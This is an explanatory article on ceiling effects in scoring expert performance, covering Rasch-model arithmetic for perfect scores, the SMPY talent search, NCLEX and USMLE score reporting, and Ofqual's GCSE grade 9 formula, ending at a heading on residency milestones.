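# Ceiling Effects and Top-Band Scoring in the Assessment of Expert Performance

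## What a ceiling effect is and where it comes from

A ceiling effect occurs when a measure cannot record how far strong performers exceed its upper limit, so the differences between them are lost. Suppose two candidates both score ten out of ten on a mathematics examination, but one barely managed it and the other could have answered far harder questions. The marks are correct as a count of right answers, but anyone who uses them to compare the candidates will conclude that the two are equally good. A survey with a top income bracket of "$100,000 a year or more" has the same defect, since someone who earns $500,000 ticks the same box as someone who earns exactly $100,000.

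The effect matters most when the people being assessed are very good. School examinations, professional licensing, judged sports and the grading of AI models' answers all sometimes involve candidates who are better than the scoring scheme can record. Examiners have dealt with this in quite different ways, and the reason the scheme cannot record higher performance determines which of those ways can work.

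### Scoring schemes and their limits

Examiners often score from a rubric, a written list of criteria, sometimes with levels or weights attached. They can do this analytically or holistically. The *Assessment Glossary* of the US National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) defines analytic scoring as scoring each critical dimension of a performance separately, then combining the values into an overall score. In holistic scoring, the judge assesses the performance as a whole, still using specified criteria. An analytic marker might give an essay 4 for structure, 5 for evidence and 3 for style and add them up, while a holistic marker would place the same essay directly in a grade. Clinical examiners call a holistic score a global rating.

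Both methods can hit a ceiling, and the ceiling can come from the scale, the criteria or the judge. The scale creates a ceiling when it has no higher score. An examiner who has given one piano recital 20 out of 20 cannot give a higher score to a better recital that follows. The criteria create a ceiling when they leave out whatever makes the work better. If a rubric has lines only for structure, evidence and grammar, an essay earns nothing for an original argument. This is a case of what test specialists call construct underrepresentation, a term NCME applies to any test that fails to capture important aspects of what it is meant to measure. The education scholar Royce Sadler based a critique of preset criteria on the same gap. The judge creates a ceiling by failing to recognize what makes the work better. For example, a teacher may mark a proof as correct and move on because she does not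 see that its method also solves a much harder problem.

Fixing one of these problems does little to fix the others. An examination board gains nothing by extending its scale from 20 points to 100 if it still awards marks only for structure, evidence and grammar. Adding a criterion for originality does not help either if the markers cannot tell an original argument from an odd one.

### The arithmetic of full marks

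The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch devised a simple model of how ability turns into marks. The model places candidates and criteria on one scale, so that the difficulty of a criterion and the ability of a candidate have the same units. The probability P that a candidate meets a criterion is then

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

A candidate whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance. One unit higher the chance is 73%, and four units higher it is 98%. (With a rival piece of work in the criterion's place, the same formula gives the chance that one piece beats the other, which is the model behind comparative judgement.)

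Each criterion also provides information about the candidate, equal to P(1 − P), where P is the probability that the candidate succeeds on it. The information is greatest, at 0.25, when success and failure are equally likely, and shrinks towards zero as success becomes certain, because an examiner learns little from an expected outcome. The information from separate criteria adds up, and one divided by the square root of the total is the standard error, which is roughly the error to expect in an estimate of the candidate's ability.

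Take a rubric of ten criteria, all of difficulty 0, each worth one mark.

| Ability | Chance of meeting each criterion | Expected score out of 10 | Chance of full marks | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.0 | 0.1% | 0.6 |
| 2 | 88% | 8.8 | 28% | 1.0 |
| 3 | 95% | 9.5 | 62% | 1.5 |
| 4 | 98% | 9.8 | 83% | 2.4 |

As ability rises, each additional unit adds fewer marks to a candidate's expected score. Improving from 0 to 1 adds 2.3 marks, while improving from 3 to 4 adds 0.3. Two candidates with abilities of 2 and 4 will both get full marks almost a quarter of the time. The standard error of the stronger candidate's ability estimate is 2.4, which is larger than the 2-unit gap between them.

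Even that figure makes the test look better than it is. It is an approximation that works best with many criteria and mixed results, but at ability 4 the usual result is a perfect score, which gives no finite estimate. The standard method, maximum likelihood, picks the ability that would make the observed answers most probable. For nine out of ten on this rubric, that is the logarithm of 9/1, or about 2.2. A much lower ability would make the nine successes improbable, and a much higher one would make the single failure improbable. With ten out of ten, there is no failure to limit the estimate. The probability of a perfect score is 28% at ability 2, 83% at ability 4 and 98% at ability 6, and it keeps rising without reaching a peak, so the estimate is infinite.

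Wright (1986) held in *Bayes' Answer to Perfection* that the sensible response to a perfect score is to "give harder items". The worked example supports this. Ten criteria of difficulty 3 would give the candidates at abilities 2, 3 and 4 expected scores of 2.7, 5.0 and 7.3. Their ability estimates would have standard errors of about 0.6 or 0.7, and the best candidate would get full marks only about 4% of the time.

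Harder items are not always available, though, and an examiner may still need to report a finite number. For that case, Wright proposed treating the decision to set the test as a sign that somebody thought it suited the candidate, and adding that belief to the data as a few imaginary answers, half right and half wrong. On the ten-criterion rubric, if the belief counts as one imaginary answer, the perfect scorer's estimate is about 3.0, with a standard error of 1.4. If it counts as two, the estimate falls to 2.4. The candidate's answers are the same in both calculations, so the difference comes entirely from the examiner's prior belief.

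Twelve years later he set out eight such methods in Wright (1998), *Estimating Rasch Measures for Extreme Scores*. One common method subtracts a fraction of a mark from the perfect score before estimating. On the ten criteria, subtracting a half, a third or a quarter gives 2.9, 3.4 or 3.7. He thought most of the difference between the methods was hair-splitting, and he was probably right for estimating the average of a large group. But none of the methods can show which of two perfect scorers is better, because each gives both candidates the same number on the same items. *Handling Extreme Scores in Vertically Scaled Fixed-Length Computerized Adaptive Tests* (2022) still treats unbroken runs of correct answers as a common practical difficulty, even in school tests that choose later questions based on earlier answers.

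### Evidence from a harder test

The Rasch model shows how full marks can hide differences between candidates, but it cannot establish that real candidates with full marks differ or that the differences have any consequence. Testing this requires measuring the same people again on a test with a higher ceiling and following them over time. The psychologist Julian Stanley began such a project, the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2006) reviews its design and results. Lubinski and Benbow both later directed the study, so the review is an insiders' account.

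The children were mostly 12 or 13 years old, and almost all had scored in the top 3% on an ordinary achievement test at school. On tests of that kind, the scores of very able children pile up at the top. Stanley therefore gave them the SAT, a US college entrance test with a mathematics and a verbal section, meant for students four or five years older. Few of the children had formally studied algebra, but their scores spread out much like those of high school students. Children who had looked nearly alike on the school tests now had scores ranging from modest to above the admission cut-off of many elite universities.

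Stanley and his successors recruited several cohorts with rising score thresholds. Members of the first cohort, found in 1972–1974, needed at least 390 in mathematics or 370 in the verbal section, which put them in roughly the top 1% of their age group. Members of the third, found in 1980–1983, needed 700 or 630, which about one child in 10,000 reached. By age 33, about 25% of the first cohort, more than 30% of the second, and more than 50% of the high mathematics scorers in the third held a doctorate (counting degrees in law and medicine), compared with around 1% of the US population.

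Because the cohorts grew up at different times, the comparison between them mixes ability with changes in education and the economy. Lubinski and Benbow therefore worked with Jonathan Wai to compare children within the first two cohorts, all of whom were in the top 1%. They compared the top quarter by SAT mathematics score, with a mean of 620, with the bottom quarter, with a mean of 455. Some twenty years later, the top quarter had done better on every outcome reported: doctorates, doctorates in science and technology, high incomes, patents, and tenure at one of the fifty highest-ranked US universities. Lubinski and Benbow (2021) report a similar pattern in *Intellectual Precocity* among more than 2,300 participants, using the sum of mathematics and verbal scores and including publications among the outcomes. The bottom quarter of the top 1% also did far better than the general population.

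The same children's later test scores make this an example of a ceiling effect. By high school, both quarters scored close to the maximum on the SAT, and the test no longer readily distinguished them. A researcher who had waited until they were 17 would have found nearly the same scores in two groups that went on to have very different careers. Whether the same test had a ceiling depended on who was taking it, and a few members of the third cohort reached its maximum as young adolescents.

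A ceiling can also hide a person's relative strengths. Teachers may suppose that a child with top marks in every subject is equally gifted in all of them, a belief that psychologists of giftedness call multipotentiality. Researchers also gave 563 of the participants tests of spatial ability, again designed for high school seniors. By age 48, those who had published in the humanities or social sciences tended to have been stronger in verbal than in spatial ability as children, while those with patents tended to have been stronger in spatial ability. Lubinski and Benbow argue that the same tests at 17 or 18 would not have revealed these differences, because essentially all the participants would have scored near the top.

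In a 2005 letter in *Science*, 79 university administrators and researchers argued that there was little evidence that people with the very highest test scores go on to more successful scientific careers, since too many other factors play a part. This is a version of the threshold view, which holds that ability stops making a difference beyond a certain point. Lubinski and Benbow reply that earlier studies could not have detected a difference. A fair test of the threshold view needs large samples, decades of follow-up, and enough headroom in both the ability test and the outcomes measured. The last condition is easy to overlook. Among the men, 87% of the first cohort and 96% of the third cohort's high mathematics scorers had a bachelor's degree by 33, while the figures for doctorates were 26% and 50%. A study that recorded only bachelor's degrees would have met a second ceiling, in the outcome,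 and might well have reported a threshold.

So the reply refutes the claim that scores within the top 1% predict nothing, but it does not show that the ability behind the scores caused the careers. Higher-scoring children may have differed from the others in family income, schooling, ambition or encouragement. The study also makes the cause harder to identify because, as Nature (2016) reported, Stanley wanted to nurture the children as well as study them, and many went through enrichment programmes. Lubinski and Benbow conclude that enough special education of this kind raises the odds of an exceptional career. If the highest scorers received more of it, or were more confident because they knew their scores, some of the gap between the quarters would be an effect of the testing.

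Park and colleagues (2008), in *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity*, sorted 1,586 participants by their highest degree. They found that, among people with the same level of degree, the share with a patent or a scientific publication still rose with the early SAT score. This makes it harder to attribute the whole pattern to the opportunities a doctorate brings, but home background and motivation remain possible explanations.

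The scores also don't predict much about any one person. The study also followed a group of graduate students from leading US science and engineering departments. In their mid-thirties, 26.6% of them held patents, compared with 19.0% of the talent-search participants with one-in-10,000 mathematics scores, presumably because the students had already chosen the kind of work that leads to patents. *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females Four Decades Later* (Lubinski, Benbow and Kell, 2014) reports that, in a follow-up of two cohorts after about forty years, 4.1% had tenure at a major research university, which is a high rate for any population but still a small minority.

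Stanley could also use a harder test that already existed for older students. It had an answer key, so he was not limited by the scoring criteria or the judges. Assessors of experts often lack this advantage, because examiners of surgeons or concert pianists, for example, have no more advanced group whose test they could borrow.

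## Licensing tests that stop measuring above the pass mark

Stanley needed a harder test because he wanted to tell very able children apart, but a licensing body only has to decide whether each candidate is safe to practise. A nurse far above the required standard gets the same licence as one who just meets it, so the test doesn't need to separate them. The body may even prefer a test that doesn't, because a question that separates good candidates from excellent ones takes the place of one that could separate safe candidates from unsafe ones.

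The Rasch model shows roughly how much precision a test loses at the pass mark when some of its questions are made harder. Suppose a board can ask 70 questions and sets the pass mark at ability 0. If all 70 questions have difficulty 0, the standard error for a candidate at the pass mark is about 0.24. If the board replaces half of them with questions of difficulty 3, to learn more about its best candidates, that standard error rises to 0.31. A candidate slightly below the standard, at −0.3, then passes by luck about 17% of the time instead of 11%. The standard error for a candidate at ability 3 falls from 0.56 to 0.31, but this doesn't help the board, because it would license her either way.

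### The NCLEX stopping rule

Nursing regulators in the United States rely on the National Council Licensure Examination (NCLEX), which the National Council of State Boards of Nursing (NCSBN) runs in separate versions for registered and practical nurses. Both versions are adaptive. According to NCSBN's *2026 NCLEX Examination Candidate Bulletin* (2026), the computer re-estimates the candidate's ability after every answer, then picks a question that the candidate should have about a 50% chance of answering correctly, while keeping to fixed proportions for each content area.

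So the NCLEX gives a strong candidate hard questions, whereas the imaginary board aimed all its questions at the pass mark. The computer uses the pass mark to decide when to stop the test, which has 85 to 150 questions and a five-hour limit. Fifteen of the questions are unscored trial questions, according to the nursing-education company ATI (2026), so between 70 and 135 count. Once a candidate has answered 85 questions, the computer ends the test as soon as the 95% confidence interval around her ability estimate lies entirely above or entirely below the pass mark. If that never happens, she continues to question 150, and the final estimate alone decides the result. If she runs out of time before answering 85 questions, she fails. If she runs out of time later, the final estimate decides.

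NCSBN states the pass mark in logits, the units of ability and difficulty in the Rasch model. It set the mark for registered nurses at 0.00 in April 2016, and its board voted to keep it there in 2018 (NCSBN, 2018) and again in December 2022.

Suppose a candidate's true ability is 2. In a walk-through of the method, NCSBN (2022) puts the ability estimate after one correct answer at around 0.5, with a very wide interval. The next question has a difficulty close to that estimate. If she answers it correctly, the estimate rises again and the interval narrows a little. She soon faces questions of difficulty 2 and gets about half of them wrong. A candidate at the pass mark also gets about half wrong, but on easier questions.

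The table shows when tests would end for candidates like her. It assumes that every scored question is marked right or wrong and that its difficulty exactly matches the candidate's ability. Real tests fall somewhat short of this because the computer must also cover the content areas, and some questions carry partial credit.

| Estimate above the pass mark (logits) | Scored questions needed for 95% confidence | Total questions answered |
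|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 171 | 150 (the maximum) |
| 0.4 | 96 | 111 |
| 0.5 | 62 | 85 (the minimum) |
| 1 | 16 | 85 |
| 2 | 4 | 85 |

For the candidate at 2, the stopping rule alone would end the test after about four scored questions. Her interval would then run from roughly 0 to 4, just enough to rule out a fail but not to show whether she is barely competent or exceptional. Because of the minimum length, the test continues to 70 scored questions, which narrows the interval to about 1.5 to 2.5. That would separate her from a candidate at 3, though not reliably from one at 2.4.

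She learns almost none of this, only that she passed. She can infer little from the length of her test, because it stops at 85 questions for everyone about half a logit or more above the pass mark. Only candidates who fail receive a performance report, which lists their relative strengths and weaknesses to help them prepare for another attempt.

Publishing the estimates would remove the ceiling in the reporting scale, but the test's criteria would still impose one. Nursing instructors write NCSBN's questions about entry-level practice, and NCSBN's *Computerized Adaptive Testing (CAT)* defines a candidate's ability as her level of entry-level knowledge and skill. A nurse with twenty years in intensive care might get a very high estimate, but it would reflect how well she knows what a new nurse should know and leave out most of what makes her an expert.

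### How a licensing score became a ranking

American medicine took longer to adopt pass/fail results. Most doctors there take the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), which has three steps. Step 1 covers the scientific foundations of medicine, and Step 2 Clinical Knowledge (Step 2 CK) covers their use in patient care. Students usually take both before residency, the hospital training that follows medical school, and take Step 3 during it. In a report on a March 2019 conference on scoring, USMLE described the examination as designed for "maximum precision at the pass/fail point". USMLE nevertheless gave candidates a three-digit score on each step, and residency programmes used these scores, especially from Step 1, to choose whom to interview.

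Programme directors had practical reasons for relying on USMLE scores. In 2019, 38,376 applicants competed for 32,194 first-year positions. The average applicant sent 90 applications in 2018, up from 78 in 2014, so a programme might receive about a hundred applications for each place. Many medical schools had replaced graded marks with pass/fail, and programme directors had little trust in the schools' own evaluations, since schools want their students to get places. The USMLE was the only standardized measure that covered applicants from every kind of school, including those trained abroad.

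Some programmes rejected everyone below a chosen score. Many people at the conference thought this practice was more of a problem than the existence of a score. A cut-off gives the examination a weight of 100% at that stage of selection, and they suggested that there might have been no controversy if programmes had given it 10% or even 25%. Given this incentive, students sensibly put their effort into the examination, sometimes at the expense of what their schools were teaching. Attendees also raised concerns about students' wellbeing and about differences in average scores between racial groups.

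The examination's sponsors, the Federation of State Medical Boards and NBME (the National Board of Medical Examiners), announced in February 2020 that Step 1 would become pass/fail. USMLE's *Step 1 pass/fail score reporting implementation date* (2021) set the date for 26 January 2022. USMLE (2020) said the change was meant to reduce the overemphasis on Step 1 scores among students and programme directors while still letting state boards use the results for licensing. USMLE (2021) explained that a successful candidate's report would contain only the word "Pass". As with the NCLEX, candidates who fail receive more detail, with a chart of how far they fell short and feedback on each content area.

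Pass/fail reporting created a low ceiling in the reported results. According to USMLE's *Examination Results and Scoring*, the pass mark is equivalent to 196 on the old scale. In 2021, the last full year of numerical scores, first-time candidates from US and Canadian schools averaged 231, which is 35 points above that mark. Students who would once have received 200 and 260 now have the same result on their transcripts.

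Pass rates fell at the same time. *Assessing the Impact of USMLE Step 1 Going Pass-Fail* reports a drop from 95% in 2021 to 91% in 2022 among students at US MD-granting schools, and from 82% to 74% among first-time candidates trained abroad. One plausible explanation is that students prepared less because a high score no longer benefited them, and some misjudged how much preparation they needed to pass. But the sponsors had also scheduled a review of the pass mark to take effect on the same day as pass-fail scoring, so a stricter standard may account for part of the fall.

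### Whether selection moved to Step 2

Step 2 CK kept its three-digit score, which made it an obvious replacement. *Tipping the Scales*, an article on plastic surgery, reports that in surveys carried out before the change, programme directors expected to give more weight to Step 2 scores, research output and letters of recommendation. *The Changing Landscape of Pediatric Cardiology Fellowship Applications* (2026) reports that many educators have since come to rely more on Step 2, or on letters and the national ranking of the applicant's school.

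*Analyzing Predictors of Interviews Across Surgical and Nonsurgical Specialties* used records from 2018 to 2024 in a Texas database of residency applications. Step 2 scores predicted interviews in all the specialties examined, but honours grades from clerkships (students' placements on hospital wards) were the strongest predictor in most of them. These results show that Step 2 scores mattered, but not that they came to matter more. The 2019 conference report had already noted a growing tendency in some specialties to screen applicants on Step 2, so part of any increase might have happened without the change to Step 1. On the evidence to 2026, a shift towards Step 2 is likely, but its size is unclear.

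Programmes that rank applicants by Step 2 scores need to know how large a difference has to be to mean anything. According to USMLE's guidelines on interpreting scores (2024), the standard error of measurement is about 5 points, so about two-thirds of a candidate's scores on repeated tests would fall within 5 points of her true score. The standard error of the difference between two candidates' scores is larger, about 8 points, because both scores contain error. USMLE treats two candidates as likely to differ in proficiency if their scores are at least two of these standard errors, or 16 points, apart.

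A 16-point gap is large on this examination. USMLE's sample *Step 2 CK Score Report* (2026) gives a mean of 250 and a standard deviation of 15 for recent first-time candidates from US and Canadian schools. In the 2024 guidelines, an applicant with a score of 260 is at the 76th percentile, meaning that 76% of the comparison group scored lower. By USMLE's criterion, someone would need 276 to be clearly better than her, and 275 is already at the 99th percentile, so almost none of the people who outscored her are clearly better.

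The scale runs to 300 and hardly anyone reaches 280, so scores do not pile up at the top as they did on the school tests that Stanley's children took. Strong candidates are hard to tell apart because their scores are close together compared with the measurement error. That error may also be larger for them than the published average, since the examination is designed to favour precision at the pass mark. USMLE's *Change to Step 2 CK Passing Standard Begins July 1, 2025* (2025) raised that mark from 214 to 218, which is more than two standard deviations below the mean.

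Still, a selector does not need near-certainty. If one applicant has 270 and another 260, and nothing else separates them, a standard error of 8 points implies roughly a 90% chance that the first knows more of what the examination covers. With scores of 262 and 260, the chance is about 60%. A programme that rejects everyone below 260 treats a 260 and a 280 as equally acceptable for interview, yet it will reject an applicant whose true score is 262 about a third of the time. USMLE advises using scores together with course grades and faculty evaluations, and not selecting on small differences alone.

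### Whether a bare pass is enough

There is a strong case for licensing examinations to report only whether a candidate passed. The state board makes the same decision with or without the score, and withholding it stops others from using small differences that the examination was not built to measure. It also frees students from competing for points that have no bearing on whether they are safe to practise.

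Selectors object that taking away a score does not reduce the number of applicants, and that directors who can't rank them by one measure will rank them by another. The conference report warned that removing scores in isolation could create new difficulties for applicants and programmes. In 2020 the sponsors said they were not hurrying the change, partly because it risked greater reliance on school reputation and other subjective factors. Graduates of little-known schools abroad have the most to lose, because a high score was one of the few ways they could show that they were as good as graduates of famous schools.

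Reporting only that candidates passed also hides the weak ones among the strong. *The Changing Landscape* points out that low Step 1 scores are associated with failing later specialty examinations, and that the accrediting body for residency programmes tracks how many of their trainees pass those examinations. A programme director therefore has a legitimate reason to ask whether an applicant passed by one point or by fifty, even if she doesn't care which of two excellent applicants is better.

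Whether the replacement is worse depends on what it is. Step 2 tests clinical knowledge, which is closer to a resident's daily work than the basic science in Step 1, so moving from one score to the other may have done little harm, though it may not have helped much either. *Pediatric residency milestone performance* reports that Step 2 scores did not predict the ratings that paediatric residents later received on the milestones, a set of levels that programmes use to track their trainees. The result covers only one specialty, and only people whom programmes had already selected, often partly on their scores. This selection narrows the range of scores and makes any real relationship harder to detect. Relying on a school's reputation would be harder to defend, since it describes the applicant's classmates as much as the applicant.

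The change to Step 1 was a limited trial of pass/fail reporting, because directors could still use another numerical score from the same examination. The objection would be much stronger if Step 2 also became pass/fail, because programmes would then have to depend on clerkship grades, letters and reputation, or develop their own test to separate good applicants from excellent ones.

The 2019 conference also discussed reporting scores in broad bands, such as quarters or fifths, as a compromise. Bands would stop directors from comparing a 262 with a 260 when both fell in the same band, but they would make the boundaries matter more. On the 2024 figures, the top fifth of Step 2 candidates would begin at about 262. All candidates above that boundary would receive the same result, and an applicant whose true score lay exactly on it would land in the lower band about half the time.

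## GCSE grade 9: a top grade awarded by formula

Most pupils in England take GCSE examinations at about 16 and receive a grade in each subject. Until 2017 the grades ran from A* down to G. The share of candidates with the highest grades had grown over the years, and the regulator, Ofqual, replaced the letters with the numbers 9 to 1, with 9 at the top. Ofqual had the exam boards award the first 9s to a fixed share of each subject's strong candidates, calculated by formula, rather than start from a description of grade 9 work.

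### From A* to 9

In February 2013 the education secretary asked Ofqual whether the reformed GCSEs, which would have more demanding content, needed a new grading scale to set them apart from the old ones. Ofqual's *Why 9 to 1?* (2017) recounts that the regulator first proposed eight grades. People who answered its consultation wanted more grades above C, but not if that meant far fewer below it, so Ofqual settled on nine. English and mathematics moved to the new scale in 2017, and other subjects followed from 2018.

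Ofqual's *Nine years of GCSE grades 9 to 1* (2025) says grades changed from letters to numbers for two reasons, to allow finer distinctions at the top and to make clear which version of the examination a student had taken. Grades 7, 8 and 9 cover the old A and A* range. The bottom of grade 7 lines up with the bottom of the old A, and Ofqual's *GCSE 9 to 1 grade scale explained* (2025) lists only two other points where the scales meet, at 4 and C and at 1 and G. A 9 has no letter equivalent. Ofqual (2017) told schools that it was "not the same as A*" and that fewer students would get it. At the time, about 8% of 16-year-olds' results were A*s, and Ofqual's modelling put the share of 9s at about 5%.

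Ofqual considered reporting marks, scaled scores or percentiles, all of which would have separated the best candidates more finely than grades. It rejected marks because some years' papers are harder than others. Scaled scores would have required several competing exam boards to make the same score mean the same thing. With percentiles, a student's result would depend on who else took the subject. Ofqual also thought that finer scales would suggest more precision than an examination has, a problem that arose when residency programmes compared a 262 with a 260.

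### Choosing where grade 9 begins

*Setting the grade standards of new GCSEs in England* (2016) explains why Ofqual did not describe grade 9 work in words and ask examiners to find the lowest mark at which candidates' work met the description. A single description would have had to cover every subject, and choosing sample work of matching quality in, say, art and physics would have been extremely difficult. Even with agreed samples, examiners would have had little confidence in the boundary marks they chose.

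Ofqual (2014) recalled that the government planned in the mid-1980s to tie GCSE grades to written criteria, but that this proved impossible "despite heroic efforts". In the 2014 consultation, 50% of respondents still ranked written criteria first, while 42% ranked statistical methods first. Most organisations, including all four exam boards, preferred statistical methods.

Another option was to continue the spacing of the lower grades upwards, which is roughly how the boards had set A*. Suppose grade 4 begins at 50 marks out of 100 and grade 7 at 80. Grades 4, 5 and 6 are each 10 marks wide, so grade 8 would begin at 90 and grade 9 at 100, a perfect score. If another board's paper had grade 4 at 40 and grade 7 at 70, grade 9 would begin at 90. Ofqual rejected this method because the results would have been unpredictable and inconsistent between boards.

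In 2014 Ofqual chose a flat rule, under which the top 20% of candidates at grade 7 or above would get a 9. About 30% of those with at least an A were getting an A*, so a 9 would be somewhat rarer than an A*. But some subjects attract much stronger candidates than others. Benton (2016), in *A possible formula to determine the percentage of candidates*, calculated that the share of Classical Greek pupils with the top grade would fall from 66.9% to 17.0%, although studies had consistently found the subject to be among the hardest GCSEs. In business studies, 3.6% of candidates had an A* in 2014 and 3.7% would have received a 9, so the new top grade, though intended for exceptional work, would have been slightly easier to get than the old one. Ofqual feared that differences like these would influence which subjects students took.

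Benton, a researcher at Cambridge Assessment, proposed a sliding rule instead. Ofqual's *Decisions on setting the grade standards of new GCSEs in England* (2016) adopted it for the first award in every subject:

Percentage of those at grade 7 or above who receive a 9 = 7% + 0.5 × (percentage of candidates at grade 7 or above)

If 20% of candidates in a subject reach grade 7, the formula gives half of 20 plus 7, or 17. Grade 9 goes to 17% of those candidates, which is 3.4% of all candidates.

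| Candidates at grade 7 or above | Share of these who get a 9 | All candidates who get a 9 | Under the flat 20% rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| 20% | 17% | 3.4% | 4.0% |
| 60% | 37% | 22.2% | 12.0% |

The two rules award the same share of 9s when 26% of candidates reach grade 7. On 2014 results, the formula would have given a 9 to 40.9% of Classical Greek candidates, compared with 16.7% under the flat rule. That year, 62.4% of them got an A*.

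Each board set the grade 9 boundary at the mark that came closest to producing the percentage. The boards calculated this using 16-year-olds whose primary school test results they could trace, then applied the boundary to everyone. They placed grade 8 halfway between 7 and 9 in marks, so if grade 7 began at 140 and grade 9 at 180, grade 8 began at 160. Usually, fewer than half the candidates between the two boundaries reach that midpoint, because fewer candidates get the highest marks. In Ofqual's modelling of English language, 16% of students reached grade 7 and 2% reached grade 9, but only 7% reached grade 8.

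### Whether the formula treats subjects fairly

The formula is based on the assumption that when a larger share of a subject's candidates reach grade 7, those who reach it are also stronger on average. Benton modelled the ability of each subject's candidates as a bell curve of fixed width, placed further to the right for subjects with abler candidates. He set grade 7 at 0.8 on a common scale and grade 9 at 1.78, so that about a fifth of all results at grade 7 or above would be 9s. If 20% of a subject's candidates lie above 0.8, then 3.4% lie above 1.78. If the curve moves right until 60% lie above 0.8, about 23% lie above 1.78. In this model, the percentage of candidates at grade 7 or above who get a 9 very closely follows a straight line, 6.3% plus 0.53 times the percentage of all candidates who reach at least grade 7. Benton rounded these numbers so that people could do the sum in their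 heads.

He also had evidence from real results. Across 49 subjects in 2015, those with more candidates at grade A or above tended to have a larger share of those candidates at A*, with a correlation of 0.79. Benton compared this pattern with earlier Rasch estimates of how hard an A* was to get in each subject. A*s were, if anything, harder to get in the subjects with more high grades, so lenient grading did not seem to explain the correlation. He found the same relationship between exam boards within a subject when he replaced the grades the boards had awarded with predictions from candidates' other results.

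This is good evidence for a sliding rule over a flat one, but it does not determine how many 9s there should be in total. Ofqual also modelled 5%, 10% and 15%, and chose 20% because it wanted the top grade to be somewhat rarer than A*.

The choice of rule could also change how subjects compared. In 2014, candidates earned 51,000 A*s in mathematics and 32,000 in English. The formula would have produced 22,000 and 21,000 grade 9s, cutting mathematics' lead from 19,000 to 1,000 with no change in the students' work. Some mathematics groups objected. Ofqual replied that similar proportions were not unreasonable in two subjects that nearly everyone takes, and pointed out that the flat rule would have left a lead of only 2,000.

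### Grade 9 after the first year

Each subject used the formula only once. Since then the boards have had to carry the first year's standard forward, using statistics and examiners' judgement. Ofqual's *Requirements on setting GCSE (9 to 1) grade boundaries* (2016), a consultation on the detailed rules, made the bottom of grade 9 one of four key boundaries that boards must keep consistent with the first award. Boards would then calculate the bottom of grade 8 from the boundaries on either side, as before.

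Under the method Ofqual set out, the boards first use the cohort's results in the national tests at the end of primary school, known as key stage 2, to predict how many students should reach each key grade if standards stay the same. A cohort with stronger earlier results gets a higher prediction. Examiners then read work from around the marks the prediction suggests. Under Ofqual's *Reviewing GCSE, AS, A level and level 3 project outcome data*, a board that considers the work not comparable should provide compelling evidence. For the November examinations, Ofqual's *November 2024 and January 2025 data exchange procedures* also require boards to explain how they awarded grade 9.

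So a later candidate can receive a 9 for matching the standard of the first 9s, however many others do the same. But Ofqual does not appear to have published a description of that standard. The highest grade covered by its grade descriptors for *English language* (2017) is grade 8. Teachers needed a description of grade 9 in 2021, when schools decided the grades because the government had cancelled examinations during the pandemic. *GCSE Grade Descriptors* (2021) included one, for that summer only. For ancient languages, it required secure achievement of everything listed under grade 8, with "stronger performance in most or all aspects of the grade 8 statements". A teacher could use this to look for better work of the same kind, but it did not specify how much better the work had to be, or whether a quality missing from the grade 8 list would count.

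### The 2026 results and the National Reference Test

Published figures for the 2026 results differ because they cover different groups. Ofqual's *GCSE, level 1 and 2 results 2026 at a glance* (2026) counts all 5,720,045 GCSE results in England, of which 21.8% were at grade 7 or above. Whittaker (2026), in *GCSE results day 2026*, gives 23.1%, with 5.2% at grade 9, the same as in 2025. He does not state the population, but his mathematics figures rise from 21.5% to 22.3% at grade 7 or above, matching the 0.8-point rise that Ofqual reports for 16-year-olds. His figures therefore probably leave out older students, many of whom are resitting. If so, between a fifth and a quarter of the 16-year-olds' results at grade 7 or above were 9s, close to the share the formula was meant to produce.

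The increase in mathematics followed an instruction from Ofqual. Predictions based on primary school results cannot reflect improvement during secondary school, so Ofqual introduced the National Reference Test, which a sample of students in England has taken each year since 2017 in English or mathematics. According to Ofqual's *National Reference Test annual statement 2026* (2026), more than 13,500 students at 350 schools took part in 2026. The share performing at grade 7 or above in mathematics was 23.9%, up from 19.9% in 2017, and the confidence intervals do not overlap.

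Ofqual had some reason to be slow to act on the rise. Results usually dip when an examination is new and recover as teachers get used to it, so part of any gain since 2017 may reflect familiarity. Only 1.3 points of the four-point gain came after 2019, by which time Ofqual expected the new GCSE to have settled in. It made no adjustment in 2019, 2024 or 2025. In 2026 it judged that the trend was sustained and required the boards to take it into account, which made the mathematics boundaries for grades 5 to 9 lower than they would otherwise have been. Whittaker reports that this was the first time the test had directly influenced grades, and Meadows (2026), in *The 2026 National Reference Test*, describes the effect as a small increase in higher grades.

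The reference test reports results only at grades 7, 5 and 4. Ofqual inferred that an improvement at grade 7 was likely to extend across the upper grades, so it lowered the grade 9 boundary. This is a reasonable guess, but the reported figures cannot confirm it. The share at grade 7 would have risen in the same way if teaching had lifted many students from a 6 to a 7 without helping the best, and it would have stayed the same if the best students had become much better but no more students had reached grade 7. Subjects such as Classical Greek have no reference test.

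### What a quota does for the best candidates

A quota lets a regulator create a scarce top grade without first getting examiners to agree on what exceptional work is. It also protects the first candidates to take a new examination, when examiners have no earlier scripts to guide them. These advantages seem larger given the failed attempts to grade by written criteria.

But the formula can only separate candidates whose marks differ. Suppose a paper is so easy that 6% of candidates get full marks in a subject where the formula calls for 3.4% to receive a 9. The board must give all of the 6% a 9 or give nobody one. Harder questions would spread these candidates out, as Stanley's use of the SAT did for able children, and the more demanding content of the new GCSEs may have helped to separate the best candidates in this way. A student one mark above the grade 9 boundary still gets the same grade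 as a student with full marks, so the reported grades still have a ceiling, though it is higher than before.

Dividing the top of the scale more finely also puts more candidates in the wrong grade. Suppose the standard error of a candidate's mark is 5 marks. A candidate whose true mark is in the middle of a 20-mark grade will get the wrong grade about 5% of the time. If the board splits that grade into two 10-mark grades, a candidate in the middle of either one will get the wrong grade about 32% of the time. Each mistake matters less because the neighbouring grade is closer in standard, but a university that insists on a 9 will still turn away some students who deserved one.

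A quota is least helpful when the mark scheme leaves out what distinguishes the best work, as with the essay rubric that had no line for originality. If an original essay loses two marks for evidence and a flawless conventional one loses none, only the conventional essay gets a 9 when the boundary falls between them. Lowering the percentage from 20 to 10 or 5 would make that outcome more likely. To reward the original essay, examiners would have to decide what makes it better, either by describing that quality in the top band or by comparing the two essays directly.

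## Residency Milestones: a top level meant for a few

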